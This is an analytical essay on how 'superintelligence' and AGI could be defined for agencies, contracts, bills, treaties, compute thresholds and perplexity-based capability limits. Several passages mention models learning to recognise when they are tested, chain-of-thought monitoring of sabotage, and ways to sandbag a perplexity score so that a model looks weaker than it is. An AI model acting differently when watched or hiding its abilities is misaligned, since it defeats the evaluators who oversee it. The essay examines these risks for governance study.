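People already use "intelligence" to mean several things, which is the case for splitting it into several terms. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, compares well-known verdicts on language models. Researchers who saw an early form of AGI in GPT-4 were judging its performance on a wide range of tasks. Yann LeCun, who said that AI wasn't as smart as a house cat, was judging how well it could plan and reason. Nguyen suggests that a separate word for each aspect of intelligence would make such debates easier to untangle, though he expects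 the disagreements to become more precise rather than end.

Splitting a word into narrower terms has helped before, as it did with "confirmed". But narrower terms can have gaps too. "Superhuman at law" leaves open which lawyers the system is compared with, and on which work. And someone who has to make a single decision about a system will need to combine the separate verdicts, so they will again have to decide how much each one should count.

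Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to stop organizing their field around AGI. They describe six traps that they think the term makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word without noticing that they have different goals. Another is bad science, because nobody can design an experiment that might refute a vague claim. For instance, they criticize researchers who credited a model with "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual scene. A third trap is presenting choices about values as purely technical.

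Their other three traps concern how the field chooses its work. Goals can become popular through luck or money rather than merit, as when researchers chase the top score on a benchmark that has little to do with real use. Developers can put off deciding what a system is for by calling it general, a word for which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight possible meanings. Finally, the people AI will affect and experts from other disciplines often have no say in the goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific and more varied goals, and wider participation in choosing them.

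They concede that they can't rule out a better definition of AGI that avoids these traps. They argue, though, that people want the term precisely because it offers one grand goal, which conflicts with having many specific ones, and that no careful definition will remove the excitement that "intelligence" and "general" create. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". But people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so this phrase could easily create an illusion of consensus too.

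Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make a good case against AGI as a research goal. It's weaker as a case against ever using the word, because some people, including those who think nobody should build such a machine, need to talk about a machine that is better than humans at nearly everything. If they dropped "superintelligence", they would need another expression for the same thing. It seems best to use narrower terms whenever they will do, and to redefine "superintelligence" only when people need to make a single judgment about a wide range of abilities.

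### "Superintelligent" for one research agency

Suppose a public agency pays teams of specialists to solve problems in 40 fields, from soil chemistry to tax law. It wants to know when to start sending every new problem to an AI system first, and to people only if the system fails. It decides to call a system "superintelligent" if it is good enough to justify this change. The agency's purpose then determines most of what the usual definitions leave open.

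| Question | The agency's choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which humans? | The best team it could hire for the problem | The agency would otherwise go to them first |
| Which tasks? | Problems like its recent ones, in 40 fields listed in advance | This is the work it pays for |
| What margin? | 91 wins in 100 blind comparisons | A small advantage wouldn't justify the disruption |
| How many exceptions? | Two fields | It can afford to keep using people first in two |
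| What budget? | The same deadline and cost as the team | It has no extra money |
| How much autonomy? | The system works alone from a written brief | The teams get the same brief |

Under the full definition, a system is superintelligent for this agency if, in at least 38 of the 40 fields, it would win at least 91% of blind comparisons with the best team the agency could hire, when both get the same brief, deadline and budget. The agency publishes its list of fields before any company enters a system, and outside judges make the comparisons.

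This is much more exact than "greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains". The words "would win" matter because results vary by chance. A system that wins exactly 91% of the time in the long run would reach 91 wins in only about six out of ten batches of 100 comparisons, so the agency should treat each batch as evidence and run more comparisons when the result is close. The definition is still somewhat inexact because equally qualified judges can prefer different answers.

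On similarity, the definition gets the clear cases right. It excludes a pocket calculator and a system that can only prove theorems. It is stricter than Bostrom's 1998 definition in one way, since the system has to beat whole teams. The budget also makes the classification depend on the price of computing. A system doesn't qualify if a problem costs $200,000 to run on it and $50,000 to give to a team, but the same system can qualify if computing becomes four times cheaper. The agency wants this result, but most people would find it odd to say that a machine became superintelligent because prices fell.

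The definition also doesn't cover whether people could control the system. If the agency announced that superintelligence had arrived, Strawson's objection would fully apply, so the agency would do better to use a plainer label in public, such as "first-choice system".

Nobody knows yet whether the concept is fruitful, but the agency could find out by testing systems in 35 fields and checking whether those that do well in nearly all of them also do well in the other five. If they usually do, the definition supports predictions about untested work, which is what Carnap wanted from a concept. If they don't, the definition is only a rule for purchasing, though it may still be useful for that.

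The definition is weakest on simplicity. A full test would take 4,000 comparisons, which at $50,000 per human team would cost $200 million, excluding computing. The agency could instead collect comparisons from its ordinary projects over several years, but by then the company would probably have replaced the system. The agency can still rule out weak systems cheaply by starting with the three fields it expects to be hardest, since a system that falls short in all three can't succeed in 38.

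## Can a law, contract or company policy turn on whether an AI is superintelligent?

A definition of "superintelligent" in a law or contract has to work between people who want different answers about whether a system qualifies. If qualifying would cost a company money or keep its product off the market, its lawyers will look for every gap in the definition. A research agency that defines the term for its own purchasing has no reason to fool itself about whether a system qualifies.

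### Three kinds of trigger

A legislature that wants to stop drunk driving can write the rule in several ways. It can forbid driving while impaired by alcohol, since impairment is the property it cares about. It can forbid driving with more than 0.08 grams of alcohol per 100 milliliters of blood, which is a proxy for impairment. Or it can let a licensing office decide who is unfit to drive, and punish anyone who drives without a license.

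A rule about impairment itself has the right target, so it covers a driver who is dangerous at 0.07. But drivers may not know whether they are breaking it, and courts have to settle the borderline cases. With the blood limit, everyone can know where the line is, but some people who drive safely at 0.09 are punished. The licensing office can deal with cases nobody foresaw, and anyone can look up its decisions. But someone still has to tell the office what makes a driver unfit, or "unfit" will mean only that the office decided against the driver.

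Superintelligence makes it harder to choose between a rule based on tested abilities and one based on a proxy for them. A ban on building a machine has to apply before the machine exists, but developers can't test its abilities until they have at least partly trained it. Proxies are easier to apply in advance, but a proxy that tracks ability this year may stop doing so when training methods change.

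### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI tried all three kinds of trigger in their commercial relationship. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI, and its nonprofit board would decide when the company had met the definition. Microsoft could therefore lose valuable rights based on how the board applied a phrase as loose as "most economically valuable work".

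The $100 billion standard in the leaked agreement, reportedly from 2023, replaced that phrase with a profit figure. The figure made more sense as a way to divide the proceeds of an investment than as a measure of intelligence, because it was reportedly the most that OpenAI's early investors could receive. Even so, the reported test was whether OpenAI's systems could generate that profit, and an accountant can count only profit the company has already earned.

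In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end upon that verification or in 2030, whichever came first. This took the decision away from an interested party, but the companies announced no definition for the panel to apply. They also made less depend on the panel's decision by extending Microsoft's license for models and products through 2032, whether or not OpenAI reached AGI.

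Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, Microsoft keeps its license through 2032 but loses exclusivity. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". When OpenAI suggested in September that AGI might have arrived with Astra, no payment to Microsoft depended on whether it was right.

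Dates and dollar limits worked well for two companies that mainly needed to divide money. They don't help a legislature that fears a dangerous machine, because neither measures what the machine can do.

### Definitions in bills, a petition and a treaty

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

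- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

The autonomy requirement is vague, since "long stretches" could mean an afternoon or a year. The performance requirement doesn't specify which humans, at what cost, or how to count domains. A machine could match people in six domains out of ten but not on most tasks, if 70% of all tasks belong to the other four domains. The last requirement is hedged twice, and an ordinary programming agent that can edit its own software might meet it, so the other two requirements do most of the excluding.

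These gaps matter less than they might, because a developer's duty to submit a system depends on whether training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, not on the definition of superintelligence. The definition mainly describes what the department should look out for.

The Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 has similar wording, but a person's liberty depends on how it is read. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. A prosecutor could argue that today's leading models already "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, citing physics calculations, mathematical proofs and unfamiliar games. The defense could reply that "human" means a competent professional, and point to the office work that Epoch AI would have rejected.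 Both readings are reasonable, but an engineer would be guilty only under the prosecutor's. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This sets a much higher bar than either bill. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, and the statement doesn't specify the margin, the permitted exceptions or the budget. The prohibition would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely, but nobody has the job of deciding when either condition holds. This wording is good enough for a petition, because signers need only agree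 about the clear cases, but a court would need more precise wording to decide the unclear ones.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI whose cognitive performance is superhuman enough that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition uses the danger to set how far an AI must surpass humans, so it doesn't need a list of tasks. But it leaves out the AI's access to money, laboratories and computer networks, and people's defenses, which would also affect whether the AI could destroy humanity.

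Nobody could run that test safely, and the draft treaty doesn't require it. Anyone who trains a model above the treaty's computing limits without permission counts as trying to build superintelligence. The upper limit is 10^24 operations, and inspectors would monitor training above 10^22. These limits determine who has broken the treaty, while the definition of superintelligence only states its purpose.

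### Leaving the decision to a regulator

The main federal bills of December 2026 rely on a regulator's decision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to organize evaluations of advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, these powers depend on whether a model is dangerous, so no official would have to decide whether it was superintelligent.

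MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organizations. SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. Its sponsors had published an outline two weeks earlier, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

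"Dangerous" has missing parameters too, such as dangerous to whom and in whose hands. But a regulator can publish standards that fill them in, and revise those standards when a new kind of danger appears. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, a company also learns how the law applies to it before it acts, whereas an engineer charged under the Sanders–Casar bill would learn this at trial. The drawbacks are delay and dependence on the regulator's skill. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

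SAFE would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Such a bound needs a unit of capability, which the center would have to choose.

| Text | Trigger | What it leaves open | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 operations for testing, with a separate definition of superintelligence | Which humans, how to count domains, cost, ease of modification | Department of Energy |
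| Sanders–Casar bill | Matching people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | Which humans, how broad a range, cost | Prosecutors and courts, with a new department |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Significantly outperforming all humans | Margin, exceptions, cost, individuals or teams | Nobody named |
| Draft treaty | Ability to destroy humanity, with computing limits as a proxy | The machine's resources and people's defenses | The treaty's own agency |
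| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | What counts as too dangerous | Regulator, using outside testers |
| FRONTIER Act | Power to block dangerous models | What counts as too dangerous | Regulator, using outside testers |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Safety standards and limits on growth | The standards, and the unit of growth | Regulator and Commerce Secretary |

### Counting operations

Laws already in force mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts. For a typical language model it is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 operations.

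The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, and the European Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. The Act therefore combines a proxy for capability with the decision of a named body.

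California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers of such models have to publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The model in the example above would count under the EU's rule but fall just below California's threshold.

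On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them far fewer. Models below that threshold included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). McCandlish added that relying on the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, outside regulation.

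This is serious evidence against California's proxy. If Anthropic has trained even one model above the line, it still counts as a frontier developer, but many of the law's duties apply only to the models above the line. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish's figures already include the later stages of training, so counting those stages wouldn't close the gap. But McCandlish did say "most", and a commenter replying to backslashN notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute.

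Training compute fails as a proxy for ability because people keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Suppose training a model to a certain level of ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations today, and methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years it takes about 3.3 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's. After four years it takes about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both.

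Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June. On the same assumption, a tenfold cut would make up for about two years of progress, but it would also cover more models that nobody worries about. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do. If so, the proposal is not simply self-serving, but outsiders can't check the comparison because other developers keep their figures secret.

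A fixed threshold for one training run doesn't measure how much computing a company uses in total. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because running experiments and producing training data use so much of it. A limit on a company's total computing might therefore work better than a limit on each run, though it would also restrict work unrelated to building a more capable model.

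The draft treaty has a larger margin, since its upper limit is 100 times lower than California's threshold. Threefold yearly gains in training efficiency would use up that factor of 100 in a little over four years. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, which would otherwise weaken the limit. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters may soon miss dangerous projects. Another possible proxy is pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026) considers as a basis for limits in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

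### When faster research is the trigger

A company can also write a trigger for itself. Anthropic's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), include a threshold for AI that automates AI research, the process that I. J. Good thought would lead to an intelligence explosion. One way to meet it is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires the following:

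- Anthropic must "observe or expect" that overall AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI.
- The pace must also be double the fastest that the company has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, rather than extra staff or computing power.
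- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

The policy explains "double" with an example. If computing grows threefold in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years of progress in one year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Doubling progress in this sense takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, because computing power contributes the rest of the progress and grows at its old rate. If researchers' labor and computing for experiments matter about equally, labor would have to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner, so she guesses that labor would currently have to increase about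 tenfold. "AI has doubled our research" could so describe very different situations, and the footnote excludes most of them.

This definition has far more parameters than any of the statutory definitions, but it doesn't specify how to measure overall capabilities or how soon an expected acceleration must arrive. The threshold also counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that the trigger in an earlier version of the policy had come to depend on personal judgment rather than on tests specified in advance.

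In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents. For its next assessment, METR sent people to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed staff and studied internal data, and METR took no payment.

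The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

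The estimate also depends on which models are included. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A threshold of exactly 2 is well within the uncertainty, so these measurements can't show whether Anthropic was above or below it.

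In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which the company thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the later evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it by November.

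On November 10 Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the filing for its stock market launch. It based this on its expectations for future models and its "overall rate of progress", and not on its observations of current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains why a policy might allow this. Benchmarks show that research has accelerated only after the research is over, so a company that waits for them may act too late.

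But an expectation differs from a measured rate as a trigger. "We expect progress to double" can be true even if progress never doubles, because it describes what the company believes. METR's figures concern a rate of progress already seen in Anthropic's data, so they can support the forecast but can't confirm it. Zinner points out that Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, saying it could help other developers.

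There is also a dispute about what caused the speed-up. In a post added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. AI programming agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's speed-up looks similar but came about a year later, so it may have the same cause. METR, which had access to unpublished evidence on the cause, attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. The policy requires only that this explanation be *plausible*, so Anthropic could meet the threshold even if nostalgebraist is right.

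Much less depends on Anthropic's definition than on the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, because crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy lists plans for this stage, such as recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

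### Different decisions need different triggers

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, shows how much a definition can affect planning. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, it was 2116. A government that planned for "AGI" without choosing between these could start preparing 69 years too early or too late. In a wargame, policy advice also varied with the definition of AGI.

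Sarma and colleagues advise governments to match each trigger to the decision it controls. Changes in what AI can do should prompt safety and security measures, while job losses and changes in productivity should prompt help for workers. They suggest that planners give more weight to forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon if AI systems independently complete software projects lasting several weeks or substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

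The software trigger is fairly easy to check once someone specifies the projects and how often a system must succeed. The research trigger needs a more precise definition, because 50% could mean a share of tasks, hours or results. If AI writes nearly all of a laboratory's code while people still choose every experiment, it has automated most of the programming hours but few of the decisions about what to study.

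## Could a single measurement set the limit on AI capability?

Training compute is a poor basis for a limit because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less of it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested measuring the trained model instead. He proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, two of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, asked for limits on how far AI may exceed people. If perplexity could measure that distance, it would provide a scale for "greatly exceeds the best humans".

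### How to calculate perplexity

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In later stages, mainly reinforcement learning, they reward it for good answers. Pretraining loss describes the model at the end of pretraining.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model "I really like" and note the probability it assigns to "chocolate". We do the same for the other tokens, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

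L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^L

Here N is the number of tokens. Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.5, "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, so the loss is 0.84 and the perplexity is 2.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens.

Three losses matter for OpenAI's proposal:

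| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Bits per token after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | 1.43 |
| 0.76 (when models began solving open mathematical problems) | 2.1 | 47% | 1.10 |
| 0.69 (middle of the range Pachocki warns about) | 2.0 | 50% | 1.00 |

The last column is there because a good predictor is also a good compressor. It can use short codes for the tokens it expects and long codes for the ones it doesn't. Pachocki thinks AI's intelligence comes mostly from training better compressors on huge amounts of data, and that the many other techniques developers use mostly make use of that intelligence.

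### What OpenAI proposed

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. The values of 0.99 and 0.76 come from *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph, in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models to get better at recognizing when they are being tested.

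He therefore wants developers to commit to a first limit "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be. He expects new capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but would not necessarily stop there. Developers would also need to agree in advance on a number for the milestone, such as how much deliberate sabotage a successor monitoring tool has to catch, because otherwise they could call almost any new tool a successor.

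In their November 30 essay, Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They named no number and, as The Rupture Brief points out, didn't propose an outside body to check compliance. They did write that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this hurt its competitive position. They suggest Pachocki's perplexity as the measure. Perplexity is calculated from a model's loss in predicting text, so the proposal depends on whether that loss can be used to compare a model with people.

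### One text, two scores

Developers would have to compare models with each other before comparing them with people. The formula makes this harder because it divides by the number of tokens, and each developer decides how to split text into tokens.

Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, so that the negative log probabilities add up to 300 for each. The first model's tokenizer splits the text into 300 tokens and the second's splits it into 400, so their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. Their perplexities are then 2.7 and 2.1. That gap is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the models that began solving open mathematical problems, although neither model here is better at prediction.

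On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, Davidmanheim objected that a limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first, because its models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal and that the difference was easy to adjust for. Davidmanheim answered that people who want a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave their rivals to explain why the rule has to change to be fair.

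The employees are right about the arithmetic. If the text has 1,200 characters, both models have a loss of 0.25 per character. But dividing by characters gives a fair comparison only if both developers use the same text. At present each uses its own code, and a tidy, repetitive codebase is easier to predict than a messy one. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's loss curve on December 4 and warned that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable.

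Even slopes need care, because models that improve by the same percentage can have different slopes. If both models in the example improve by 10%, the total falls from 300 to 270, and the losses fall by 0.10 and 0.075.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily put together a shared text for testing everyone's models. The third party would have to keep the text secret, since a model that had trained on it would predict it far too well.

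### Similar losses, different abilities

A shared text would make losses comparable, but Kaplan's more basic objection is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. He supported this with the losses of OpenAI's models and their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. The last column of the table adds Epoch's own scores for these models.

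| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning and scores about 15 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a much lower score. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to build models with a loss below 0.88, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

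Loss looks like an even worse measure of capability over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. But the two models differ by 27 points on Epoch's index.

Loss is still useful. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both outside OpenAI's line of reasoning models, and the one with the lower loss scored about 10 points higher. Among models that have had only pretraining, average benchmark scores rise almost linearly as compression improves. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2. Kaplan himself calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

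Even within pretraining, a model with lower loss can be less accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with the lower perplexity won't always select the more accurate one, because perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 at every position in a ten-token passage, so it always ranks the right token first. Its average loss is 0.51. Another model gives the right token 0.9 at nine positions and 0.2 at the tenth, where it ranks a wrong token higher. Its average loss is only 0.26, despite the error. If the passage is a computer program, that error could matter more than the higher confidence on the other nine tokens.

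In a January 2025 draft of *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws on advanced AI were mostly written on the assumption that greater capability would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. He was right about 2025, but OpenAI's pretraining began to improve quickly again in 2026, so a law written only for reasoning models would have dated just as badly.

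### Looking worse on purpose

A limit on loss gives a developer a reason to make its model look worse than it is. This is often easier than inflating a score, which is the usual aim of gaming a benchmark.

Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, so the first Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice this, but a developer could worsen the score less obviously. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.69 reserves 7% of its probability at every step for a meaningless token that never occurs. Every real token's probability falls to 93% of what it was, which adds −ln 0.93, or about 0.07, to the loss and brings it to 0.76. The developer can restore the original loss at any time by deleting the token.

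Auditors could read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to see whether it has abilities its developer hid. They would have more trouble judging changes that might be innocent. A company could switch to predicting several tokens at once, or choose training data that happens to worsen the score, for reasons unrelated to the limit. Larsen and colleagues concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, provided nobody sabotages it deliberately.

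Developers could also obey the limit and put their effort elsewhere. Kaplan expects them to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Anthropic also worries that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused improvements an overhang. If someone stole those improvements, or if the developers lifted the limit, progress could catch up very fast. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems without breaking the limit.

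They think the limit would still be worth having if a reasonable third party ran it, because even a temporary delay gives people more time, and developers could later add restrictions on reinforcement learning to the same standard. That seems right if the first limit leads to others, but Kaplan's worry is more serious if companies treat the first limit as sufficient.

### Seven times faster, on one measure

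OpenAI's data are also relevant to how soon any limit would matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

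METR has since estimated that OpenAI's loss is improving four to ten times faster than before, depending on how one fits the trend lines, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). But neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own shows a matching break. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggested a possible reason: models can also get better at using extra output, such as long reasoning, which can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. OpenAI's gains may have come mainly from better use of output before 2026 and more from lower loss since. If so, "AI progress became seven times faster" is true of OpenAI's loss but not of its benchmark scores.

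The acceleration may be partly a recovery. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described Spud, the code name for a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research, and METR's graph bends at about the same time. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary research, and then trained larger models in quick succession. Anthropic's curve fits this account fairly well, since its models' loss kept falling before 2026 and its acceleration since then is less clear than OpenAI's.

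The measurements may also be unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen code to test on. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, but says the graph may not correct for a change OpenAI made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens.

### Several measures instead of one

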